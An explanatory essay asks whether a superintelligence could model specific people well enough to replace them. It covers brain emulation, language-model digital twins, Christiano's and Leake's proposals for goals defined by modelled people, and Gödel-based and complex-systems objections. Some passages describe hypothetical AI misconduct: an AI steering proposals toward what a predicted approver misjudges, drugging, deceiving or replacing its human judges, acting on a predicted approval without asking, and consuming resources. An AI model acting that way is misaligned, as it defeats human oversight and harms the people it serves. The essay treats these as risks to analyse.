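# Could a Superintelligence Emulate a Specific Group of People Well Enough to Stand In for Them?

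## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a machine could model specific people well enough to take their place. The model might give the advice they would have given, do their work, check an AI's plans on their behalf, or work out what they would come to value if they had a very long time to think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, mentions, for example, the hope that copies of trusted people could supply extra human thinking during a dangerous period of AI development.

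The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes much the same definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The AI would have to emulate specific people, such as one company's board or seven named philosophers, so a model of a typical board would not be enough.

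The claim is that a superintelligence could model a specific group of people well enough that the model's outputs could replace the group's own in a stated job, with almost nothing lost. Such a model is a stand-in. "Almost nothing lost" is roughly what Yudkowsky (2016) means by an "adequate" simulation in *Faithful simulation*.

The sentence contains five premises, and each needs its own test:

1. **Computability.** A computer program can, in principle, reproduce whatever determines what people say and do.
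2. **Information.** The superintelligence can get enough facts about these particular people, from their records, their brains or both.
3. **Computing power.** A machine that somebody could actually build can run the model fast enough to be useful.
4. **Tolerable error.** The mistakes that remain do not matter for the job.
5. **Interaction.** All of this holds for several people who persuade, correct and annoy one another, as well as for each of them alone.

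The claim needs all five, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. For example, the argument that an AI could copy a person because brains are physical and computers can model physical things supports only computability.

The premises also depend on each other. How much information and computing the modeller needs depends on how much error the job can tolerate, so no one can say whether there is enough data about these people until someone specifies the job. Informal debate often skips this step. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on why a superintelligence might find humans too complex to simulate, considers the reply that an AI could simulate them "well enough for its purposes". Whether that reply is right depends almost entirely on what those purposes are.

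### Simulation, emulation and digital twin

Uploading a mind was already a staple of science fiction when Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave the idea its technical form. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The plan was to scan one particular brain in detail and to build software from the scan that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by running the other's low-level operations in software. (This is how an old console game runs on a laptop.)

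In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail.

Anna runs a café and answers every complaint herself. A simulation of Anna is anything that takes in a complaint and produces the reply she would have written. Even a few rules on an index card, such as "apologise" and "refund anything under ten euros", could be a simulation if the replies matched hers. An emulation of Anna would turn the complaint into signals from model eyes, pass those signals through a model of her neurons and their connections, and use the output to move model fingers that type the reply.

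Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict version. Write x(t) for the complete state of the original at time t, I for its inputs and O(t) for its outputs. The original obeys

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

and the model obeys

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t)).

The model simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same function as f once the states of the two systems are paired. The index card fails the second condition because its rule for getting from complaint to reply has nothing to do with f. Where the card works, it does so because somebody chose its outputs to match the original's.

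Philosophers sometimes use "simulation" more widely. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) contrasts simulating a brain with duplicating it, and notes that the philosophy of AI tends to blur the two. In that usage, an emulation running on an ordinary computer would presumably still count as a simulation.

A digital twin models one named person from records of what that person has said or done, and today it is usually a language model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common method, which is to give someone a long survey, hand the transcript to a language model, and ask it to predict the person's answers to further questions. One dataset made for this purpose, Twin-2K-500, contains more than two thousand people's answers to 500 input questions and 88 held-out ones.

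Anna's twin would get her old replies to customers, perhaps a survey of this kind, and then a new complaint. Nothing in the twin corresponds to her neurons, so it is a simulation. It is also incomplete by design, since *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs captures a whole person.

A twin of Anna has to capture more about her than what is true of café owners in general. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models people's Facebook posts and having the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. It compared the results with the answers the same models gave without any posts, and with values typical of the general population. The posts did not consistently help. The models were old, including GPT-4, so this is weak evidence about current systems. But this is the right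 comparison to ask for when someone reports an accurate twin.

(Neuroscientists use the phrase for something else. A "digital twin brain", in the sense of the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, is a model of one person's brain that its makers keep updating from new measurements. That is nearer to an emulation. "Digital twin" below always means the model that works from records of words and acts.)

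How much of a brain must a model contain before it is an emulation at all? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the 2008 distinction and add a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, has the requirements in plain form:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
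- An accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which at the level of single synapses, constrains it.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- It represents each neuron by at least a "point neuron", a unit that fires but has no internal geometry.
- It runs at the timescale on which neurons fire.

A model can meet this minimum standard and still be a terrible copy. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. A model of Anna's brain with the right wiring but badly chosen synapse strengths would be an emulation, but it might not be able to hold a spoon. The website's list also omits plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns, so a model could qualify as an emulation even if it couldn't remember the previous day's complaints.

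The paper defines a "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website defines it as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The discussion below uses the paper's definition. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a "whole brain" in this sense may lack up to about 8.6 billion of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out levels of success for brain copies. At level 4, the copy shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species. At level 5, its activity resembles one particular brain's more than any other's. At level 6a, it can fill a social role, such as a job, and in the limiting case people who know the original cannot tell whether the original or the copy is answering. Levels 6b and 6c concern conscious experience and personal identity.

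The claim about stand-ins belongs at level 6a because it concerns whether the copy can do the job, and leaves open whether the copy is conscious or is the same person. But Sandberg and Bostrom set all of level 6 aside as poorly understood, and thought it not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would guarantee it. The lower levels may not be necessary either, since a digital twin might fill some narrow role without reaching any of them.

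### Exact match and distributional match

An exact match is what the person would have said or done on that occasion. In a distributional match, the emulation gives each possible response with the same probability as the person would.

Suppose Anna refunds the bill seven times in ten when a customer finds a hair in the soup, depending on how her morning has gone. If she would have refunded it this Tuesday, a model that matches her exactly would refund it too. A model that matches her distributionally would refund it with probability 0.7.

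The two standards can conflict. A model that always refunds will match Anna's decision 70% of the time. A model that refunds with the correct 70% probability, independently of her choice, will match it only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The second model represents Anna's habits better but predicts her individual decisions less accurately. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same conflict in real systems, where training on large collections of human responses improves the match to distributions, but a better match can reduce accuracy on single responses.

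Sandberg and Bostrom use a distributional standard. They accept that noise or chaos may make an emulation diverge from its original, and require only that it stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Anna herself might reply differently if the same Tuesday could be run twice.

In much of the survey literature, though, "distribution" means the distribution of answers across people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show how matching that distribution differs from matching individuals. If a set of synthetic answers reproduces the human distribution perfectly and we reassign the answers to people at random, the distribution stays the same, but the answers no longer carry any information about any individual.

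A smaller version of this problem arises with one person. If Anna is gentler with polite customers than with rude ones, and sees equal numbers of each, a model with the preference reversed would refund just as often overall. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), on language models that play shoppers, has a definition strict enough to catch this. Let h be the conversation so far, u what the real customer says next, û what the simulated customer says next, and Φ a procedure that sorts either reply into a decision state. The simulator has "decision fidelity" if

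Φ(û | h) and Φ(u | h) have the same distribution.

A stronger, conditional version requires the agreement to hold separately among customers who later bought and among those who did not, so that errors in one group cannot cancel out errors in the other.

### Four jobs for a stand-in

**Answering a survey** can be the least demanding job. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) ties the required fidelity to how the answers will be used. A researcher who wants a population average needs only the average answer to each question. One who studies how common different answers are also needs the distribution, and one who wants particular people's answers needs fidelity to each individual.

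With a specific group, that last situation arises as soon as somebody asks who holds which view, and today's twins handle it poorly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they model. Wang and colleagues likewise found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who departs from the average.

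**Doing someone's work** is a task that companies have already begun to give to AI. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications and let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026) describes a video-game media company in Shandong, China, where staff put questions to the avatar of a former colleague. Stoller's *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (2026) covers a proposal for applicants to send a twin to the first interview.

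An emulation can do much of this work even if it differs greatly from the original. People who ask a departed colleague's avatar where a file is want the right file, whether or not the avatar sounds like the colleague. Smaller differences matter when the job is to supply one person's judgement. Allaire's employees presumably want to know what Allaire thinks, so a sensible answer that he would have rejected is a failure.

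**Approving an AI's actions** is a job of that second kind. Personal AI agents make many permission requests, and *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) presents a neural network built to predict which ones a given user would grant. The network is designed not to predict that a user would grant a narrow permission but refuse the broader one above it in the hierarchy. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores predicting a user's decisions from their own past decisions and from those of other users who behave similarly.

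Average accuracy is a poor guide here. A stand-in that is right on 99% of 1,000 requests still gets ten wrong. Ten needless refusals would be a nuisance, but a single mistaken approval could empty a bank account. The requests are not a random sample either. If the AI that seeks approval also chooses what to propose, it may, by accident or otherwise, propose exactly the actions that the stand-in misjudges.

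The idea of **deliberating for years about values** comes from proposals for "indirect normativity", which define an AI's goal in terms of what an idealised process, such as people deliberating, would conclude. In *Indirect decision theory*, for example, the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good a person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise. He did not think the result was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible".

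This stand-in can't be checked against any record, because the person never did the reflecting. It would also have to learn and change its mind over the years as the person would have. An emulation without plasticity would therefore be useless for the job, as would a twin that copies today's opinions perfectly but never revises them. Nobody could reasonably demand an exact match over so many years. But a skew too small for any survey to detect could grow over that time, and in a group, each member would be responding to remarks that the others' skews had already distorted.

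## The case that a superintelligence could do it

A brain is a physical object and computers can approximate physical processes, so a computer can approximate a brain. Brains are also noisy, so a copy of Anna could contain small errors and still match her about as well as she matches herself from one day to the next. A superintelligence would presumably also have better scanners than today's neuroscientists and learn more from each scan.

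Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns the first part into an explicit argument, so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey laws and interact lawfully.
2. Within centuries, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
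4. So there will be such an AI within centuries, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Chalmers derives it from the claims that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. Presumably nobody would copy a brain particle by particle, but if a model made of simplified neurons turned out to be too crude, there would always be a finer level to try. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because Chalmers asks only that it replicate "approximate patterns of behavior".

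This is an argument that human-level AI is possible, so it doesn't matter whose brain is emulated. To make a stand-in for Anna, somebody would also have to measure or infer her own starting state, x(t) in Sandberg and Bostrom's equations, and the argument doesn't show how to do that.

Some philosophers reject the first two premises. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if brains can exploit such processes, engineers could build artificial devices that exploit them too. Human-level AI would then still be possible, but the superintelligence would have to build Anna's copy out of special hardware and could not just run it as a program. A dualist might say that something non-physical helps to move Anna's fingers. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for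 this version of it, but he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The argument from noise, which relies on the distributional standard, is that a model can behave within Anna's normal range if its errors are smaller than the variation already present in her brain. But even a small error can matter, because it can push the model's decisions the same way every day, whereas noise pushes Anna's different ways on different days. A model that makes every inhibitory synapse 1% too weak might be wrong by less than the ordinary noise at each synapse, and could still make the emulated Anna permanently more irritable than the real one.

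It seems safe to expect a superintelligence to be better than people at designing microscopes and interpreting what they show. But Chalmers warns that greater intelligence improves another capacity only if the two are correlated, and that this is a separate question for each capacity. The ability to model people seems likely to be correlated with intelligence, because so much of it is inference. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene consider a whole-brain emulation plausible, but they weigh its fidelity against the resources needed to collect the data and run the model.

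There is also an argument that people are easier to infer than they look. Minds are fragile, in the sense that a slightly wrong model of a brain may produce nonsense, and this sounds like bad news for anyone who wants to copy one. In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If slightly wrong models make badly wrong predictions, then observations will quickly rule them out. A model of Anna that answers complaints in gibberish does not survive her first real email. (The argument only helps with errors that show up in the data, of course. Two models that agree about every complaint so far, and disagree about what Anna would do in a lawsuit, would both survive.)

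### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity puts a modelled person at the centre of an AI's goal. With Anna as the person, it goes like this:

1. Researchers record a great deal of data about Anna's brain, for instance by neuroimaging.
2. They define H as the simplest program that accounts for the data. In principle one could find H by searching through all possible programs. Nobody carries out the search, since the definition only has to pick out a program.
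3. They define T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. A formal specification of an ordinary programming language running with unlimited memory would do.
4. They define a process in which H uses T for as long as she likes and finally outputs a number.
5. They build an AI whose goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The number in the last step can depend on how the AI behaves, even though it is the result of a fixed calculation, because the modelled Anna has an unlimited computer. She can use it to simulate worlds like Earth, including the AI, and see what the AI does. If she gives a high number when it behaves well and a low one when it behaves badly, an AI that understands the set-up has a reason to behave well. She can also look at how the AI reasons about her.

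Mitchell Porter objected that the proposal hands the problem to imaginary people. It assumes, in Porter's view, two enormously powerful functions, one that turns a researcher into a causal model and one that gets the model to solve a problem, and then solves the problem of safe AI by applying the second to the output of the first. Porter compared this to tackling global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to tackling global warming. The alternative Porter suggested was to do the work directly, by explaining how human decision-making works, finding the standards by which people judge their own decisions, idealising the process by those standards, and building an AI that uses the result.

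Defenders replied that the AI would not need the hardware to run an upload, because it could start small and make educated guesses about what the process would output. They also argued that nobody had a promising way to attack the problem directly, and this proposal at least gave researchers something to work on. Both are fair points about research strategy, but Porter is right that the proposal can't be evidence that an AI could model a specific person well enough for the most demanding job there is, because it assumes that an AI could.

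Another objection is that even an accurate emulation could be harmed by its confinement. A person shut in a box for life with one moral question might become resentful, fall ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an emulation would do the same. The designers cannot simply remove the parts of the brain responsible for boredom and resentment, because nobody knows what else would be lost.

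Christiano answered that with unlimited computing power, the modelled person could make herself a very pleasant place to work and create colleagues, either as copies of herself or as emulations of others. Colleagues would help with the loneliness but create new problems. Without help at first, she would have to design a society, keep it productive, and stop both its values and her own from drifting. She might also become distracted by attractive companions she had created and never answer the question. Small early choices about her surroundings could lead the whole process to a different result. Christiano conceded that her values might change in other ways too. For example, if she discovers that she is hypothetical, she may well revise her views on how much hypothetical people matter.

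These problems would occur even if the emulation were perfect. If someone would go mad in a box, a perfect copy of them would too. A more faithful emulation of Anna more reliably gives the AI the answer she would have given under the same conditions, even when bad conditions would have made her answer a bad one.

### Reasoning about a person without running one

The modelled Anna may use more computing than the universe could supply, in which case no AI could run the process. Christiano argues that an AI could still follow the proposal, because it needs only beliefs about what the process would output, and these can be reasonable without being exact.

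Mathematicians know roughly how many prime numbers there are below 10^100, though there are far too many for anyone to list. About one number in 230 in that range is prime, which gives roughly 4 × 10^97 primes. Similarly, an AI might be confident, without simulating any of Anna's deliberations, that she would give a low number to a world full of torture. Humans can already work that out. If the AI can follow any reasoning that humans can, it should avoid whatever they expect the modelled Anna to condemn.

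The comparison is a little too favorable, because the theorem that guarantees the estimate for primes has no counterpart for Anna. Some processes also allow no shortcut at all. A practical risk is that if an AI strongly optimizing for a better estimate found no easier way to get one, it might turn everything within reach into computers to run more of the calculation.

A subtler doubt is that reasoning about people may not be so different from emulating them. Suppose the AI wants to know what Anna would conclude about a question she has never considered. If its reasoning has to weigh the considerations roughly as she would, the AI has in effect built a low-compute imitation of her. The imitation might be subtly wrong in ways that matter morally, and there would be no exact copy to check it against. Christiano's response was that reasoning about a perfect emulation of a human is much the same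 task as reasoning about a human. People and existing software already make many calibrated predictions about what somebody will do, with far less computing than a brain uses. It is much less clear whether a person's best philosophical thinking, which the proposal needs, can be predicted with so little computing.

The strongest objection uses a cryptographic hash, which is a kind of fingerprint for a file. Anyone can compute the hash from the file, but nobody can practically recover the file from the hash. Suppose the designers replace Anna's brain data in the definition of H with its hash and an instruction to search all possible files for the one that matches. If the hash is long enough to rule out accidental matches, the definition still picks out the same Anna and the same number. The designers know where the hash came from, so they can still say that torture would probably lower the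 number. The AI can't learn this from the definition unless it breaks the hash.

So a goal can be perfectly precise and still be useless to the system that has to pursue it. Humans are good at predicting other humans, but the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow their methods. It could also ask people for help, but it isn't obvious what it should ask, or how they could answer, when nobody knows how to define even "torture" formally. In practice, the designers would give the AI the data instead of the hash. But an AI with a brain scan it can't yet interpret would be in much the same position, at least at first, which is when its designers most need it to behave.

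### QACI: asking a real person a different question

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) keeps the idea of a goal that depends on what a person would say, but it starts from a real event. The procedure is simple enough to try in a café:

1. Before doing anything else, the AI generates a large file of random text and sends it to Anna's computer. This file is the "question".
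2. Anna opens it, thinks for a day, and sends back a file of her own, the "answer".
3. Only then does the rest of the AI start to run. Its goal depends on what Anna would have answered if the file had contained something else.

The real question is gibberish and the real answer hardly matters, because they serve only to identify a particular person at a particular time. The imagined question might be "what's a utility function that represents human values?", which is too much to answer in one day. So the imagined Anna writes down her progress, and her file becomes the question for another imagined Anna on the same morning. This continues until one of them answers with an agreed phrase followed by formal mathematics that the AI can use as a goal.

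This differs from the box in how long each person works. A hundred years of work would take about 36,500 links in the chain, but no Anna in it would work for more than a day, and each would start out exactly as sane as the real Anna was that morning. That removes most of the worry about madness but not the worry about drift, since each Anna inherits her predecessor's notes, including any mistakes she fails to notice. Each would also have the strange experience of starting her day with a message that appears to come from herself.

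Leake and Persson, working at the research group Orthogonal, have written this out as mathematics. The hard part is to say what "if the file had contained something else" means to an AI that has only a description of the physical world. Let ω be the state of the world when the question arrives and b the file as a string of bits. Leake and Persson look for a pair of programs, f and g, such that

f(ω) = (b, τ),  g(b′, τ) = ω′.

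The program f separates the world into the file b and everything else, τ. The program g combines τ with a different file, b′, to produce an altered world, ω′. Many pairs of programs could do this, some of them absurd, so the definition gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast and whose ω′ shares as much of its past as possible with the real world. This counts against a swap that also changes Anna's childhood, for example. The physics then runs forward from ω′ until a file appears that contains an answer and the right signature. The signature is computed from the answer and the question together, so stray data is very unlikely to pass for Anna's reply.

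The AI will be unsure which physics is correct and which pair of programs has found the real file. Leake and Persson's definition combines the goals from all the candidate hypotheses instead of relying on a best guess. It does this by weighted averaging or perhaps by some form of bargaining, and the AI looks for an action that scores well on the combination. One critic thought this dangerous. If 5% of the weight belongs to hypotheses in which something hostile supplies the answers, averaging gives the hostile answers some influence over every decision. Picking a single hypothesis at random would also be risky, because it would have a 95% chance of avoiding the hostile answers altogether but a 5% chance of putting them in charge.

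As in Christiano's proposal, the AI may simulate Anna in detail or make rough guesses, and can concentrate its computing power where accuracy matters most. Leake argues that the AI would have no reason to bias the simulation in its own favour, because its goal refers to what Anna would really have answered. It also can't manipulate her, since she finished before the AI started.

QACI is an improvement in one respect, because it specifies exactly which person is to answer and on which day. But a single random file and a single reply reveal almost nothing about how Anna thinks, so the AI has to infer that from the very large quantity of other data about the world that Leake and Persson expect to give it. If those data are insufficient, the AI has to guess the answer, even though the mathematics defines it.

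### From hypothetical people to real ones

Christiano later moved away from using hypothetical people, and gave two reasons. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, which is the problem the hash illustrates. The hypothetical people would also live in circumstances so unlike real life that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions that real people would not reach.

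In the newer version, the AI keeps actual people safe and gives them room to deliberate. A very long time later, when they understand much more than the AI did at the start, they score its actions. The AI tries to earn a good score, and its best strategy is probably to protect them and then do what they ask.

The obvious danger is that the AI can now reach the people who will judge it. It might drug them, deceive them, or replace them with more generous judges. Christiano's tentative remedy is to ask people at short intervals, say every hour, how much of what they value they lost by becoming the person they now are. The AI's utility is the final score multiplied by the share of value that survived each interval:

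U = S × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ),

where S is the final score, from 0 to 1, and each l is the loss over one interval. Multiplication matters here. If the AI kills someone and puts a robot accomplice in her place, that hour's loss is 100% and U is zero, however enthusiastic the robot turns out to be. Addition would let thousands of pleasant hours outweigh the murder.

Small losses also compound into large ones under this formula. A loss of 0.001% an hour leaves about 92% of the value after a year and about 42% after ten years. Christiano expected most losses to be exceptionally small, and thought this way of combining them had many problems.

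Some doubted that real deliberation is safer. A hypothetical process can be defined so that the AI can't influence it, so an AI that starts with a poor understanding of the process can correct itself later, when it works out the result more precisely. Real people would be affected by whatever the AI does in the meantime. The choice seems to depend on whether it is harder to protect real people from a powerful AI or to get that AI to understand hypothetical people.

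The change matters for the claim about stand-ins. The newer version still needs predictions about people, such as whether they will feel safe or would count some change as a loss, but it doesn't need the AI to reproduce anyone's reasoning over centuries. Christiano says outright that the AI could not predict any of these future people's statements in detail. He made the best-known proposal to build an AI's goal on a modelled person and came to prefer one that requires much less of the model, though he did not conclude that faithful emulation is impossible.

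### The hopeful and the threatening conclusions

If the claim is true, good advisers would no longer be scarce. The real Anna can think about only one thing at a time and has to open the café at eight, but a modelled Anna could follow fifty lines of thought at once, each from a different starting prompt, and use one more copy to compare the results. Leake suggests this arrangement for QACI, and suggests extending it to many people who work together and talk over video. A small group of people with good judgement could then, in effect, review every important decision an AI makes.

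The threatening conclusion uses the same premise. If models can replace people, an AI no longer needs people for knowledge, labour or approval, and so loses one reason to keep them around. It is hard to find anyone who makes this whole argument. *AI Needs Us?* includes the part about knowledge, but only as an objection to answer. It concedes that coarse models of people might be enough for routine tasks, and its reply relies on rare innovations and cultural shifts that such models would miss.

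Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, base their argument for extinction on an AI's use of resources rather than on whether it still needs people. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth in pursuit of some end of its own. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own purposes, "we tend to die as a side effect." According to The Spectator, the book does say that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, which implies that the need would end.

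That argument doesn't need the AI to emulate anybody, but emulation does come up elsewhere in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares can tell in which humanity keeps living is that an AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. They present this as a remote possibility, and not a cheerful one.

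Replacing people's labour requires even less. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the economics of artificial general intelligence, argues that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for human work, because a data centre running software can do what an employer used to pay a person for. The software doesn't have to resemble the person it replaces. A café chain that replaces Anna needs something that handles complaints at least as well as she does, and would probably prefer that it gave fewer refunds. So AI could make most people economically dispensable long before it could work out what any one of them would believe after a century of thought, which is the ability the hopeful conclusion depends on.

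Approval is different because it depends on the particular person. If a rule says that Anna must agree before an AI spends the café's money, a generic café owner's agreement isn't enough. An AI with a good enough model of Anna could predict that she would say yes and spend the money without asking her. This would save her a lot of time when the prediction was right, but when it was wrong, she couldn't find out until the money was gone. This is part of why Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued over whether a predicted overseer can do the job of a real one.

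## The case that no computer could do it

A computer can run a mind only if some program fully describes what that mind does. A New Atlantis post on brain simulation pointed out that whether such a program exists is an open question. Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by proving that human thought is not computation. Others accept that Anna's brain is an ordinary physical object but argue that mathematics or logic still prevents a computer from predicting her.

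### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can write a statement that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the statement, it would contradict itself. So it can't prove the statement, which is therefore true.

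Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine applies a fixed set of operations to fixed starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel statement that the machine can't produce as true.
3. A human can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
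4. So no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine, which has a Gödel statement of its own. The same thing happens if the engineer adds a rule that generates an endless series of such statements. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the believer in machines must first name a machine, and Lucas can then always point to something it can't do.

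The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent. To conclude that it is true, Anna has to know that the system is consistent, and when the system is a model of her own mind, that means knowing that her own reasoning is consistent. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if Anna is a machine, she may be no more able than any other machine to establish that the statement is true.

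She may also be inconsistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. If so, the argument fails, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its Gödel statement. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we drop when we notice them, and that we don't go on to believe everything. This seems true of most people, but it doesn't show that they are consistent. A contradiction might be buried too deep for anyone to draw conclusions from it, a possibility that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* includes in its survey of the debate.

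Penrose tried to improve the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and that it stays sound if we add the statement "I am F". So I can see that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true. The enlarged system can't prove that statement, yet by assumption it captures all of my reasoning. So no such F exists.

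This still depends on my knowing that I am sound, which Chalmers considers the argument's weakest point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a good reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed that the proof was wrong until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. McDermott found this too vague to test.

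Even if Anna were perfectly consistent, she would need to understand the program that describes her to write down her own Gödel statement, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that such a program might be too complicated for any human to understand. An emulated Anna could presumably learn to recognise the Gödel statements of small systems as well as the real Anna could, but both would fail to recognise the Gödel statement of a program that simulates 86 billion neurons.

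People also have blind spots. C. H. Whiteley's example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can agree with without contradicting themselves.

For stand-ins, though, the most important part of Lucas's paper is his concession that we could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. Doing a job is one such piece, and he denies only that one machine could simulate them all. David Boyer later went further and argued that a machine could simply contain everything a person ever says, because it is finite. Lucas replied that the issue is whether a computer can copy "a living me", who could still do many different things. He is right that a list of Anna's replies is no help until somebody knows what she would reply. But answering her customers doesn't require her to judge the Gödel statement of her own brain. If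 Lucas were right about everything, a machine could still do that work, and the jobs it couldn't do would be ones like reasoning endlessly about the foundations of arithmetic.

### Minds as complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith don't rely on anything so exotic. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics and deny that anyone can turn those laws into a working model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, keep the core argument of the first. Their target is human-level AI in general, but the middle of the argument is about copying brains. As Landgrebe and Smith set it out in the first edition, it goes roughly like this:

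1. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
3. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
4. So nobody can emulate them in software.

They mean "nobody" strictly. They consider emulation impossible for mathematical reasons, which they distinguish from being impossible with today's technology or breaking the laws of physics. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, and they think the same mathematical reasons rule out machines with the general intelligence of a crow.

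A complex system in their sense has seven features, described in Simon (2023), a philosopher's review of the first edition. Most are easy to see in Anna. Her brain gains and loses parts, and the parts change what they do. It runs on a steady supply of energy and so never settles into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps moving, averages over its past don't predict what it will do next, and it may be chaotic.

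Landgrebe and Smith's own examples show that their argument depends heavily on what counts as a model. They say an analytical solution to the n-body problem is mathematically impossible, meaning a general formula for the positions of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. Astronomers manage without the formula by computing the current forces on each body, moving everything forward a little, and repeating, with shorter steps when they need more accuracy. Simon mentions NASA's DART mission, which deliberately hit an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from another. An emulation would also compute the activity of neurons step by step, without a general formula.

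People are harder to model than asteroids because their brains change with experience. But a model can include rules for those changes, if somebody knows what they are. Simon adds that computers already run systems with most or all of the seven features. While a neural network is training, for instance, its parameters keep changing, it can get stuck in configurations that depend on its earlier ones, and tiny differences can lead it to different configurations. So these features don't by themselves prevent a computer from running a system that has them.

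The second premise is also less certain than "mathematically impossible" suggests. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this reply, writing that new techniques would have to be a bigger advance than the differential calculus, and that physicists as good as Feynman and Heisenberg concluded that none would come. That is a reason for pessimism, but a forecast of what mathematicians will discover is much weaker than a proof.

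Simon's other reply is a better argument for human-level AI than for stand-ins. He says we can't predict the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but we can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. That may be enough for human-level intelligence, but not for a stand-in for Anna. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that we can't model a particular person, but wrong that we can't model how people behave in general, we could have superintelligence without stand-ins.

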